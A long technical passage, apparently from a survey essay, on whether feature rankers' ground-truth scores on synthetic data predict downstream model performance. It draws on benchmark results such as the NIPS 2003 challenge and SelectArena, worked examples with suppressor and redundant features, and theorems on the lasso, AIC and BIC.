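The forest looks mediocre when judged by how many informative features it found, although its models were among the best. Most of the gap disappears in the last row, which counts redundant features as correct. This suggests that the forest often picks good substitutes, but the evidence comes from only one dataset per task.

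On average, 34% of the forest's top features were informative in classification. Even a perfect ranker would score only about 50%, because most of the synthetic datasets have 10 informative features and the average includes lists of up to 100 features.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing synthetic data with real data. Milletich and colleagues give a measure of how consistently the rankers' order held across real datasets, Kendall's W, which is 0 for no consistency and 1 for identical orders. It was 0.63 for 14 classification datasets and 0.33 for six regression datasets. For m datasets, the average Spearman correlation between two of them is

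(mW − 1) / (m − 1),

which gives 0.60 for classification and 0.20 for regression. So in regression, even model performance on one real dataset was a poor guide to model performance on another. We can't expect a ground-truth score from synthetic data to do much better. The researchers also chose each method's settings separately for the real and synthetic data, so the forest in the first row of the table may not have the same settings as the one in the other rows.

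*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods, including random selection, on 71 real datasets. It measured downstream model performance and, in separate runs, how well each method rejected added Gaussian noise. Only two of the methods with strong downstream performance, the F-test and mutual information, were also among the best at rejecting noise. The Laplacian score was good at rejecting noise, but its models did worse than models with randomly selected features. Because it ignores the target, it can detect structure in a column but not whether that structure helps to predict the target.

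Neither study's main results include a correlation between the two kinds of score. Their evidence shows that a ranker can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, but not how often this happens.

### What would an adequate test need?

An adequate test would need many more rankers than the fseval charts. The table below shows how large a Spearman correlation has to be to reach significance at the 5% level, and roughly how often a test would reach it if the true correlation were 0.5:

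| Number of rankers | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 80% |

About 30 rankers would therefore be a reasonable minimum for a single dataset. Some of these can be different settings of the same ranker, but they add less evidence than different methods because they tend to make the same mistakes.

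The rankers also have to perform differently on the data. *A Comparison of Modeling Preprocessing Techniques* (2023) reports that most selection methods chose roughly the same features on three simple synthetic datasets, and that the resulting models performed almost identically. A correlation between such similar results would mostly reflect noise. If noise causes half the variance in mean validation scores between rankers, even a perfect predictor of the true differences would correlate with the measured scores at only √0.5, or about 0.71. Generating each dataset many times with different seeds would reduce this noise and show how much the results depend on a particular draw.

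The evaluation on every dataset should include two extra rankings, an oracle ranking based on the true relevances and a random one. Comparing a downstream model's performance with each shows how much it can gain from a better ranking. On *pair*, where every relevant feature belongs to an XOR pair, naive Bayes would do no better with the oracle ranking than with the random one, so its results on that dataset could be discarded. The comparison would also reveal any cases where the oracle ranking doesn't give the best model.

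However, the correlation should exclude these two rankings because they can inflate it. Suppose seven real rankers have a correlation of zero between their ground-truth scores and model performance. Adding an oracle that comes first on both and a random ranking that comes last on both raises the correlation to 0.53, even though the scores still don't predict which of the real rankers lead to better model performance.

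The correlation should also be calculated within each dataset before averaging. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between datasets can create a correlation that tells us nothing about the rankers. Here is an invented example with three rankers:

| Ranker | R-squared, easy data | Accuracy, easy data | R-squared, hard data | Accuracy, hard data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
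| 2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

On each dataset, rankers with a higher R-squared have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −1. Pooling the six pairs of scores gives a correlation of +0.91, because every ranker does better on the easy data. An early version of the fseval dashboard, *[draft] First experimental results*, includes a warning to select one dataset at a time because the charts make sense only for individual datasets.

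Averaging accuracy over datasets before comparing rankers isn't a safe alternative, because one or a few difficult datasets can easily shift the average by more than the difference between good rankers. Ebiele and colleagues recalculated one method's average accuracy over eight datasets and found that it rose by up to 3.66 percentage points when they left out one difficult dataset, and by up to 8.66 points when they left out the three hardest.

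Tests need several kinds of downstream model because the best ranker can differ between them. In the regression tests by Milletich and colleagues, the boosted-tree method CatBoost had an average position of 1.4 out of 18 with nearest neighbours but 7.1 with ridge regression, a linear model. A single conditional inference tree averaged 12.4 with nearest neighbours and 4.1 with ridge regression. No single ground-truth score can match both orders, so a test with only one downstream model could find a strong or weak correlation just because of the model it used.

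Finally, the test should score the order of the features and their weights separately, for example with AUC for the order and R-squared for the weights. If AUC predicts model performance and R-squared does not, Overschie's explanation for FeatBoost and Infinite Selection is probably right. If neither predicts it, the problem is more likely to be the ground truth or how the models use the features.

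A test like this is practical for small models. Testing 30 rankers and the two extra rankings on 25 draws of a dataset, with 50 subset sizes and three kinds of downstream model, would require training 120,000 models for each type of dataset. Using only nine subset sizes, mostly small ones, would cut this to 21,600.

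## What do competitions and large benchmarks show about the link?

Competitions and large benchmarks compare methods on more datasets than Overschie's experiment did, and most of the data is real. Few of them report both how well a method finds the relevant features and how well a model performs with the features it selects. Schäfer and colleagues reviewed 20 earlier benchmarks of feature selection and found only five that tested whether methods choose relevant features and reject irrelevant ones.

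### Probes and error in the 2003 challenge

The earliest large test is the NIPS 2003 feature selection challenge, for which the organisers built Madelon. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, reports that 78 research groups competed for 13 weeks on five datasets with 500 to 100,000 features each. Between 30% and 96% of the features in each dataset were probes, whose identity the organisers kept secret. Each final entry contained predictions for all five datasets and a list of the features used.

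The main measure was the balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. The organisers compared entries in pairs on each dataset. If the difference in error was not statistically significant, the entry with fewer features won, and the share of probes settled only the remaining ties. Contestants therefore had little reason to remove probes unless doing so improved their predictions.

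These are six of the 15 top entries from the final round on 8 December, with all values averaged over the five datasets:

| Entry | Balanced error | Share of features used | Probes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesNN-DFT (overall winner) | 6.48% | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| BayesNN-small | 7.13% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Nameless | 7.78% | 32.3% | 16.2% |
| Ghostminer2 | 7.86% | 80.6% | 36.1% |
| CBAMethod3E | 8.14% | 12.8% | 0.1% |
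| FS+SVM | 8.99% | 20.9% | 17.3% |

Nearly half of the features in the winning entry, by Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang, were probes. An entry that used every feature would have averaged about 51% probes, so by this measure the winners hardly removed any probes.

The measure overstates how much their model relied on probes, though. On some datasets they first applied principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums. Every original feature then counts as used, even if its weight is tiny. Their Bayesian neural networks also learned how relevant each input was and could give the useless ones very little weight.

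Across all 15 entries, the Spearman correlation between the share of probes and the error is −0.29. If anything, entries with more probes had slightly lower errors, but the correlation isn't significant, because it would have to reach about 0.52 in either direction. For the 13 top entries from the first deadline, a week earlier, the correlation is −0.46, which isn't significant either.

Several entries came from the same teams, and the correlation depends on which of them we include. If we keep only the most accurate entry from each of the seven teams, the correlation is −0.50. If we then replace the winning team's entry with its BayesNN-small entry, the correlation becomes +0.07.

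Listing only the top entries also pushes the correlation down. An entry with many features and many probes lost most of its ties, so it needed a low error to finish near the top, while an entry with few features could finish there with a higher error. Probes and error would therefore tend to be negatively correlated among the top entries even if they were unrelated among all the entries. The teams also used different classifiers, and a strong classifier can make up for a poor choice of features.

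Guyon and colleagues concluded that removing meaningless features was not critical for good classification. They were surprised that some of the best entries used all the features, but added that another entry using only a small fraction of them always performed almost as well. The results support their conclusion for the best classifiers of the time, but don't show that cleaner feature sets are worse.

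### When removing useless features helps

A fairer test keeps the classifier fixed. Chen and Lin made such a comparison while preparing for the challenge and describe it in *Combining SVMs with Various Feature Selection Strategies*. They trained an SVM on all the features and then on those with the highest F-scores. The F-score, a simple filter, divides the difference between the class averages by the variation within the classes.

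| Dataset | Features | Probes | Training examples | Features kept | Error, all features | Error, features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | 10,000 | 30% | 100 | 661 | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Dexter | 20,000 | 50% | 300 | 209 | 11.7% | 8.0% |
| Dorothea | 100,000 | 50% | 800 | 445 | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| Gisette | 5,000 | 30% | 6,000 | 913 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Madelon | 500 | 96% | 2,000 | 13 | 40.2% | 13.0% |

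(The probe shares are those in the organisers' paper. For Gisette, their slides give 2,500 probes, which would be 50%.)

Feature selection greatly reduced the error on Madelon, where the SVM with all the features did little better than guessing. It made almost no difference on Gisette. On Arcene it raised the error by eight percentage points, but the validation set had only 100 examples, so that increase comes from just a few of them.

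In cross-validation on the Arcene training data, by contrast, selection had reduced the error from 11.0% with all the features to 9.3%. Chen and Lin suggest that the training sets were too small. Another likely cause is the leakage that Ambroise and McLachlan described, because the procedure calculates the F-scores on all the training data before splitting it. As expected with leakage, the estimates after selection were also far too optimistic on Dexter and Dorothea but nearly right on Gisette and Madelon, which have many more examples per feature.

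The averages over five datasets hide large differences in the final results too. On Dorothea, Chen and Lin's best entry of 8 December used no probes and had an error of 15.6%. The top entry for that dataset used all 100,000 features, half of them probes, and had an error of 8.6%. On Madelon, their entry and the top one both used no probes and had an error of 7.1%.

More recent evidence shows that the benefit of selecting features depends on the downstream model. Milletich and colleagues used their conditional inference forest to rank the features in 15 real classification datasets, each with more than 100 features, then trained three kinds of model on growing subsets of the ranked features. Using all the features instead of the top 100 raised the balanced accuracy of logistic regression by 0.022 on average, but lowered that of SVMs by 0.058 and nearest neighbours by 0.075. The full set was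 the best choice in only five of the 45 combinations of dataset and model.

Cherepanova and colleagues found that adding noise features reduced the accuracy of a plain neural network more than that of XGBoost or the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables that uses attention to weigh its inputs. We should therefore expect a ranker's ability to reject noise features to be more closely linked to the downstream model's accuracy when that model is a plain network.

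### Does rejecting noise predict performance?

Cherepanova and colleagues ran nine feature rankers on 12 real datasets in which half the features were random noise. They trained a plain neural network on each ranker's top k features, where k was the number of original features. They also published each ranker's AUC for placing original features above random ones, so readers can check whether rankers with a higher AUC also produced better networks.

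The random features filled less than 10% of the top k places with XGBoost or a univariate F-test, and about 19% with the worst rankers. Choosing at random would give 50%.

Averaged over the datasets, the rankers fall in almost the same order by AUC as by model performance. The Spearman correlation between their average positions on the two measures is 0.98, and it is 0.86 with 75% noise and eight rankers.

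These figures are too optimistic for anyone who has only one dataset, because averaging removes most of the noise. Correlating the published scores within each dataset, at 50% noise, gives an average of about 0.64. The result varies widely:

| Dataset | Range of AUC among the rankers | Correlation with network performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Microsoft | 0.56 to 0.99 | 0.92 |
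| Otto | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Jannis | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.55 |
| California Housing | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.00 |

On California Housing, eight of the nine rankers had an AUC above 0.99, so differences among their scores could predict little about model performance. On Gesture, the lasso ranked the original features worse than chance, and the network reached 45.8% accuracy. With random forest importance, which separated the original features from the rest almost perfectly, accuracy rose to 59.4%.

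This is the strongest evidence so far that a ground-truth score can predict model performance, but the conditions made a link easier to find. The extra features were pure noise, the network was sensitive to noise, and it was trained on any noise features the ranker selected. Cherepanova and colleagues also tuned each ranker for the accuracy of the downstream model. If the settings that raised accuracy also made the ranker select fewer noise features, the tuning improved both scores.

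SelectArena, published in October 2026, gives a very different result. To measure performance, Schäfer and colleagues trained five kinds of model on subsets of five sizes from each of the 71 datasets, for a total of 79,875 runs. The models included TabICLv2, a recent network pretrained on many other tables. In the separate noise runs, they recorded what share of the selected features were original.

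| Method | Position by performance (of 15) | Improvement over random selection | Original features among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest importance | 1 | 26.2% | 77% |
| Single decision tree | 2 | 23.8% | 71% |
| F-test | 5 | 22.8% | 92% |
| Lasso | 6 | 20.9% | 84% |
| Markov blanket | 7 | 21.2% | 62% |
| Random selection | 14 | 0% | 68% |
| Laplacian score | 15 | −18.6% | 88% |

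(The positions come from pairwise comparisons, so they don't follow the average improvement exactly. The last column is for the lowest noise level, with one noise feature for every two original ones.)

Across all 15 methods, the correlation between performance rank and the share of original features is only 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.6. Doubling the amount of noise raises the correlation to 0.23. Leaving out random selection, which is near the bottom on both measures, lowers it from 0.16 to 0.05.

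SelectArena's results probably differ from those of Cherepanova and colleagues mainly because its performance runs, unlike its separate noise runs, contained no added noise. The performance runs tested how well a method chose among real features, so a method that would have selected noise was not penalised for it when the models were trained.

The Markov blanket method starts with all the features and removes those whose information the others already contain. It selected more noise features than random selection did, yet its models were 21% better. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it tends to remove redundant features, which are common in real data. Since every method had to return a fixed number of features, removing redundant real ones left more room for noise. Removing redundant features may still help a model trained on the real features alone.

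The time limit makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Two methods that search through subsets ran out of time in nearly half of the performance runs, and the software then added or removed features at random. If this happened about as often in the noise runs, it pulled each method's performance and noise scores towards those of random selection and made the agreement between them look stronger than it was.

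Two rankers may produce similar rankings even if one uses noise features much more often. In simulations by Milletich and colleagues with few informative features, 33% of the splits in the conditional inference forest used an informative feature, compared with 8% in an ordinary random forest. On the real classification datasets, the two forests had average positions of 6.1 and 6.3 out of 17. This may be because a forest spreads its noisy splits over hundreds of features, so no single noise feature gets a high score.

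### When the added features carry information

The F-test was among the best methods at rejecting noise in both benchmarks. It did much worse when Cherepanova and colleagues replaced the random features with corrupted copies or products of the original features. The figures below show the average positions of the F-test and two other options with the plain network when half the features were extra. Deep Lasso is Cherepanova and colleagues' own method, which trains a network with a penalty on how strongly its loss responds to each feature.

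| Extra features | F-test | Deep Lasso | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.1 |
| Corrupted copies | 7.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Products | 6.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The F-test ranks corrupted copies too high because it scores features one at a time. Each copy is an equal mixture of an original feature and noise of the same size, so its correlation with the target is about 71% of the original's. If a strong feature has a correlation of 0.6, its copies have about 0.42 and rank above every original feature with a correlation of 0.3. The model then gets several noisy versions of the same information instead of features that would have added new information.

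When some features were products of others, the F-test was worse on average than no selection. In the hardest setting, where three quarters of the features were products, selecting features with it cut the network's accuracy on the Covertype dataset from 96.9% to 48.8%. Tree-based rankers could also fail badly. On ALOI, an image dataset, selecting features with XGBoost lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 45.9%.

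A high score for rejecting random noise is therefore a weaker guide to performance in these harder settings. Across the nine rankers, average position by AUC on random noise correlates at 0.51 with average position by performance on corrupted copies, and at 0.46 with average position by performance on products. Neither correlation is significant with so few rankers. Most of the disagreement comes from the F-test, and without it both correlations rise to about 0.8. But anyone who chose the F-test for its excellent noise rejection would have got poor performance in the harder settings.

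The products also show why it can be wrong to count only the original features as relevant. On the Eye Movements dataset with random noise, XGBoost ranked the original features almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993, and the network reached 59.0% accuracy. With products in place of the noise, the network reached 63.1% without any selection and 64.8% with Deep Lasso. A ranker that rejected every product would have scored perfectly, but the model trained on the features it kept would probably have been worse.

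Cherepanova and colleagues reported AUC and precision only for random noise. In all other cases they judged the rankers by downstream performance, which is sound if the aim is a good model. That choice doesn't help someone who wants to know which of the original measurements matter, because a product of two features may help the network without being a separate cause of anything.

### Do the two scores pick the same winner?

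Someone who chooses a method by its ground-truth score mainly needs the top-scoring method to perform well. When half the features were random, XGBoost and Deep Lasso tied for the best average rank by both AUC and network performance, so choosing either one by AUC would also have given the best average rank for network performance.

In SelectArena, the F-test was best at rejecting noise, and random forest importance led to the best models. Choosing the F-test would have given a 22.8% improvement over random selection, compared with 26.2% for random forest importance. That loss is modest given how weakly noise rejection and model performance were correlated. But a ranker can reject noise well and still lead to a poor model, as the Laplacian score did.

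Based on Schäfer and colleagues' ratings, random forest importance should beat random selection in about 85% of comparisons, but the F-test in only about 61%. Differences this small between good methods are hard to predict from any ground-truth score. Milletich and colleagues did not include a random baseline, so it is harder to tell how much of the performance they measured was due to the rankers and how much to easy datasets.

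The choice of features still matters with newer models. With TabICLv2, the average improvement over random selection varied by 15.8 percentage points across the selection methods. For any one selection method, it varied by at most 5.4 points across the five models.

Tests on synthetic data can also misrepresent a method when their signals are unlike those in real tables, and the lasso is the clearest example. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares selection methods on five non-linear formulas, each with five relevant features. In the tests with 200 features, the lasso was the worst at separating relevant from irrelevant features, behind three methods based on neural networks. It was also the worst in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (2024), which tested how many of the 100 informative features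 each method could find in a set of 200. On SelectArena's real data, however, the lasso came sixth of 15 by performance, ahead of several methods that can detect non-linear relationships.

The lasso probably finds useful features because many relationships in real tables are close enough to linear. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) similarly argues that features in real applications mostly have additive effects, which random forests and Relief can detect. On synthetic data with many features and few samples, these two methods recovered the relevant features better than methods based on neural networks on every dataset except XOR.

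The ranking of methods also changes with the number of samples. In the test with 100 informative features, LassoNet, a neural network with a lasso-like penalty, was one of the two best methods with 500 or 1,000 samples. With many more samples, QuickSelection, a method based on sparse neural networks, did equally well. A ranking from one synthetic dataset may therefore not hold for real data of a different size, even if the signals are similar.

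## Why can a correct ranking give a worse model, or a wrong one a good model?

In SelectArena, the Laplacian score rejected noise well but led to poor models, and the Markov blanket method did the opposite. Small calculations show how such mismatches arise.

### Copies of a strong feature

Suppose the target is y = 2a + b, where a and b are independent features with a variance of one. The dataset also contains a′, an exact copy of a. The variance of y is 4 + 1 = 5, and a accounts for 4 of it. Both a and a′ have a correlation of 0.89 with y, and b has 0.45, so a ranking by relevance puts a and a′ first. The share of variance explained is then:

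| Order of features | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a′, b | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| a, b, a′ | 80% | 100% | 100% |

If the ground truth ties a and a′ for first place, the first order has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with it and the second has 0, but the second gives the better model.

Copies reduce the model's performance as long as they fill the top places. With ten copies of a, b would rank twelfth, and a model with ten features would still explain only 80%. A model that gets all the features loses no performance, at least if it can handle copies.

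Even if a and a′ were two measurements with independent errors instead of exact copies, the second would add at most 0.69 units of variance in this example, whatever the size of the errors, while b adds 1.

Copies of a feature can make some models less accurate. Kohavi and John note that the accuracy of naive Bayes falls very slowly as irrelevant features are added, but may fall quickly as correlated features are added, even relevant ones. Take two equally common classes and three features that agree with the class 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. Naive Bayes multiplies their odds, which are 4, 7/3 and 7/3. When the two weaker features both disagree with the strong one, their combined odds of 5.4 exceed its 4, so the model follows them, and overall accuracy is 82.6%. If an exact copy of the strong feature is added, naive Bayes counts its odds twice, giving 16. The model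 then always follows the strong feature, and accuracy drops to 80%.

### Real features that are too weak to help

A model has to estimate a coefficient for every feature it uses, and each estimate has an error. In least-squares regression with orthogonal features of variance one, leaving out a feature with coefficient β adds β² to the expected squared error. Including it adds σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. Including the feature therefore helps only if

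β² > σ²/n.

With a noise variance of 1 and 100 examples, β has to exceed 0.1 for a feature to improve predictions. If 20 true features each have a coefficient of 0.05, including them removes 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 of error and adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, so the model predicts better without them. They help only with more than 400 examples.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) gives a more general rule, which Wu, Harris and McAuley proved in 2007. Leaving out q true features lowers the expected error if

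qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂.

Here X₂ holds the values of the omitted features and β₂ their coefficients. The matrix I − H₁ removes whatever the remaining features can predict. In the example, the left side is 20 and the right side is 100 × 0.05 = 5.

The rule also covers correlated features. With 100 examples, a feature with a coefficient of 0.2 is worth including if it is orthogonal to the others, because 100 × 0.04 = 4 is more than 1. If it has a correlation of 0.9 with a feature already in the model, that feature explains all but 19% of its variance. The 4 then drops to 0.76, which is less than 1, so the model does better without it.

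Weak features can also make a good ranker score badly. Suppose a dataset has 10 strong features, 20 weak ones with a coefficient of 0.05 and 70 irrelevant ones. A ranker puts the strong features first, the irrelevant ones next and the weak ones last. Only 700 of the 2,100 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant feature are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.33, worse than random order. Yet with 100 examples, the best model uses only the first 10 features, as it would with a perfect ranking.

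### When it pays to let noise in

Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, show that including doubtful features can improve a model, although the calculation for least squares might suggest always leaving them out. Their simulation has two equally common classes and 100,000 yes-or-no variables, of which 1,000 are weakly relevant and the other 99,000 are irrelevant. Half of the relevant variables agree with the class 60% of the time, and the other half disagree with it 60% of the time. There are only 100 training examples, too few to tell with confidence whether any one variable is relevant.

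The classifier flips variables that mostly disagree with the class, then takes a majority vote of those that agree with it in enough training examples. Helmbold and Long ran it three times with different cutoffs. Each time, the most accurate model was more than 90% accurate, even though the vast majority of its variables were irrelevant. Models in which less than a quarter of the variables were irrelevant were far less accurate.

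Binomial probabilities and a normal approximation for the vote give roughly these figures for two cutoffs:

| Minimum agreement in training | Relevant variables | Irrelevant variables | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 25 | 8 | 19% |
| 64 of 100 | 239 | 657 | 5% |

The stricter cutoff gives a precision of 76% and the looser one 27%, but the model has lower error with the looser cutoff. This is because the advantage of the relevant votes grows in proportion to their number, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the total number of votes. Both rows use the same ranking, so its AUC can't explain the difference in error. The mismatch with model error affects scores for a selected subset, such as precision.

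The result differs from the one for least squares because a majority vote gives every variable the same weight. It learns only the direction of each variable, so it doesn't add a separate estimation error for every coefficient.

Helmbold and Long also prove a general version. An algorithm is λ-exclusive if, on average, at least a fraction λ of the variables it uses are relevant. In their result, each relevant variable's advantage over guessing, γ, shrinks towards zero, while the number of relevant variables and the ratio of all variables to relevant ones both grow at particular rates. With 2 ln(32)/γ² training examples, the error of the inclusive vote goes to zero, but the error of every λ-exclusive algorithm stays above about λ/4.

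The proof assumes that the variables are independent within each class. Without this assumption, a large block of identical irrelevant variables could outvote all the relevant ones. The result therefore applies better to data with many weak, separate signals than to data with a few strong ones.

### Features that help without predicting anything

A suppressor is a feature that has no association with the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example:

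x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, y = s.

If s and d are independent, x₂ alone carries no information about y, but x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly. If s and d also each have a variance of one, x₁ alone explains 50% of the variance in y, and x₁ and x₂ together explain all of it.

A ranker that scores features one at a time will rank x₂ too low for prediction. If we add a third feature, x₃ = s + e, where e is independent noise with a variance of 2, x₃ explains a third of the variance on its own, so it ranks second. The top two features, x₁ and x₃, together explain 60%.

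Ranking x₂ high is correct by Kohavi and John's definition, which makes x₂ strongly relevant because someone who knows x₁ can still learn about y from x₂. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) takes the opposite view, that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with the "statistical association property", which a method has if it gives non-zero scores only to features associated with the target.

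The definition of relevance can change which ranker scores higher against the ground truth. Suppose the dataset contains x₁, x₂ and eight noise features. Ranker P gives x₁ and x₂ a weight of 0.5 each, and ranker Q gives x₁ a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0.

| Measure | Ranker P | Ranker Q |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared if only x₁ counts as relevant | 0.44 | 1 |
| R-squared if x₁ and x₂ count equally | 1 | −0.25 |
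| Variance explained by x₁ and the next feature | 100% | usually 50% |

Q's second feature comes from a nine-way tie, so it is x₂ only one time in nine. With the association-based ground truth, R-squared is higher for the ranker that leads to the worse model.

That doesn't make the association-based definition wrong. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. They model the reading as

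G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no association with diabetes here. But the best possible classifier makes 5.0% errors from G alone and 1.5% from G and C together, because it can subtract the effect of breakfast from the reading. A clinic that wants accurate diagnoses should record C. A researcher looking for signs or causes of diabetes would be misled by a high score for C, especially because, at a given glucose level, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

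Requiring each feature to be associated with the target by itself is too strict, since it also rejects both features of an XOR pair. Martin and Haufe agree that scoring features one at a time isn't enough, but their example, Y = X₁ · X₂ with values of 0 and 1, doesn't show this. X₁ is associated with Y by itself, because Y is 1 half the time when X₁ is 1 and never when X₁ is 0.

Suppressors matter when features share noise or a baseline. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to adjust the reading. Synthetic data can contain suppressors too. Scikit-learn's classification generator mixes the informative features within each cluster, so a feature that hardly separates the classes may still cancel noise in one that does. The generator labels such a feature informative, which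 is consistent with Kohavi and John's definition.

### Models that ignore noise or miss the signal

Even if the ground truth suits the task, the ranking may not affect the downstream model's performance. In least squares, 46 irrelevant features add about 46σ²/n to the expected error, which is 0.0046 with a noise variance of 1 and 10,000 examples, as many as in Synclf hard. Ranking all 46 ahead of a useful feature would still lower performance, but including them after the useful features would hardly change it.

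Flexible models can learn to ignore noise even with fewer examples, as the winners of the NIPS 2003 challenge did. Cherpitel and colleagues point out that accuracy often changes little when irrelevant or redundant features are included, so choosing a subset by accuracy alone may favour large subsets.

A learner known for ignoring irrelevant features can still use them and lose accuracy. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a decision-tree program, on Monk1, a small artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. Five of the tree's 15 interior nodes tested irrelevant features, and its error was 24.3%. With only the three relevant features, the error was 11.1%.

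Other models can't use what the ranker has found. Suppose y = c + 2ab, where a, b and c are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The product ab accounts for 80% of the variance and c for 20%. A ranker that detects interactions will correctly put a and b first. But a linear model without a product term can only use c:

| Order and downstream model | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
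| a, b, c with a linear model | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| c, a, b with a linear model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| a, b, c with a model that can multiply | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| c, a, b with a model that can multiply | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The linear model prefers the ranking that puts the least important feature first.

Kohavi and John construct a similar case, in which the target is true if X₃ is true or if X₁ and X₂ are both true. All three features are strongly relevant. If the model may only predict "true" when every feature it uses has a required value, it does best using X₃ alone, with an accuracy of 87.5%. Adding X₁ or X₂ lowers the accuracy.

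An irrelevant feature can even be necessary for a good model. In Kohavi and John's example, a linear classifier has its threshold fixed at zero. A column that always equals 1 carries no information, but the weight on that column acts as an adjustable threshold.

When two models perform best with different rankings, which ranking to use depends on the goal. If the classifier has already been chosen, *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* recommends building the curves with that type of classifier. If the goal is to find every relevant feature, the paper suggests keeping the top features from both rankings, provided the two models are about equally accurate.

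### The best penalty for prediction lets in noise

The examples so far depend on particular numbers. Two theorems show that choosing the right features and predicting well can conflict even with unlimited data.

The first theorem is about the lasso, whose penalty λ has to be set somehow. The usual method is to choose the λ that predicts best in cross-validation. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, prove that the penalty with the lowest expected prediction error can select the wrong features. Their proposition assumes that:

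- all the variables follow a joint normal distribution with a variance of one
- the target is correlated with exactly one feature, and the other features are independent noise
- the number of features grows with the number of examples, but more slowly than some fixed power of it.

Under these conditions, the probability that the lasso selects a wrong set of features approaches 1. The proof also shows that the chance of including noise features doesn't vanish if the number of features stays fixed. With a larger penalty, the lasso can select the right set, but it predicts less accurately.

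The conflict arises because the lasso penalty that removes noise features also shrinks the coefficient of the true feature. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 observations, a noise variance of 1, and 1,001 orthogonal features, of which only one is relevant, with a coefficient of 1. The penalty that gives the best predictions selects about eight irrelevant features on average, and estimation adds about 0.00095 to the expected squared error. A penalty strong enough to exclude every irrelevant feature 95% of the time raises this addition to about 0.00175, because it shrinks the true coefficient more.

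In this example the ranking is still perfect, because the true feature's coefficient is about 0.97, far above that of any noise feature. The selected set is wrong only because the cutoff is at zero. An ordinary regression on the true feature alone would add 0.0001 to the error, so the conflict also disappears if the lasso only ranks the features and another model makes the predictions.

Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, extend the result to correlated features and more than one relevant feature. They give bounds for finite samples and prove that the penalty chosen by cross-validation approaches the best-predicting one as the sample grows. Their theorem covers linear models with normally distributed data and few relevant features (roughly no more than a multiple of log p for p variables). They saw similar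 failures in simulations with other algorithms and with data that weren't normally distributed. To find the right features, they recommend an information criterion instead of cross-validation, and the extended BIC did well in their tests.

### Consistent selection against optimal prediction

The conflict seen with the lasso also arises with AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for deciding how many features a model should have. Both combine a measure of how closely the model fits with a penalty for each feature, which is 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC, where n is the sample size. BIC is consistent, meaning that its probability of choosing the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows. AIC isn't consistent, but its worst-case prediction error shrinks at the fastest possible rate, a property called minimax-rate optimality.

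Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proves that any consistent selection criterion for regression must have a suboptimal worst-case rate.

*Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (Casella and Consonni, 2009) restates the argument for a single feature, with normal errors of variance one. The criterion is used to decide whether the coefficient is zero or positive. To be consistent, it needs a threshold of evidence that rises as the sample grows, because otherwise it would keep admitting a useless feature some of the time. But a small true coefficient can then fall below the threshold and be missed.

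With 10,000 examples, BIC includes a feature only if its estimated coefficient is more than √(ln 10,000) = 3.03 standard errors from zero, while AIC requires 1.41. If the feature has a variance of one, the standard error is 0.01. BIC includes a useless feature 0.24% of the time, and AIC includes one 16% of the time, however large the sample is. If the true coefficient is half of BIC's threshold, about 0.015, BIC leaves the feature out about 94% of the time. Leaving it out adds 0.00023 to the expected squared error, while always including it would add only 0.0001. The ratio of these increases is (ln n)/4, which is 2.3 here, 3.5 with a million examples, and grows without limit as n increases.

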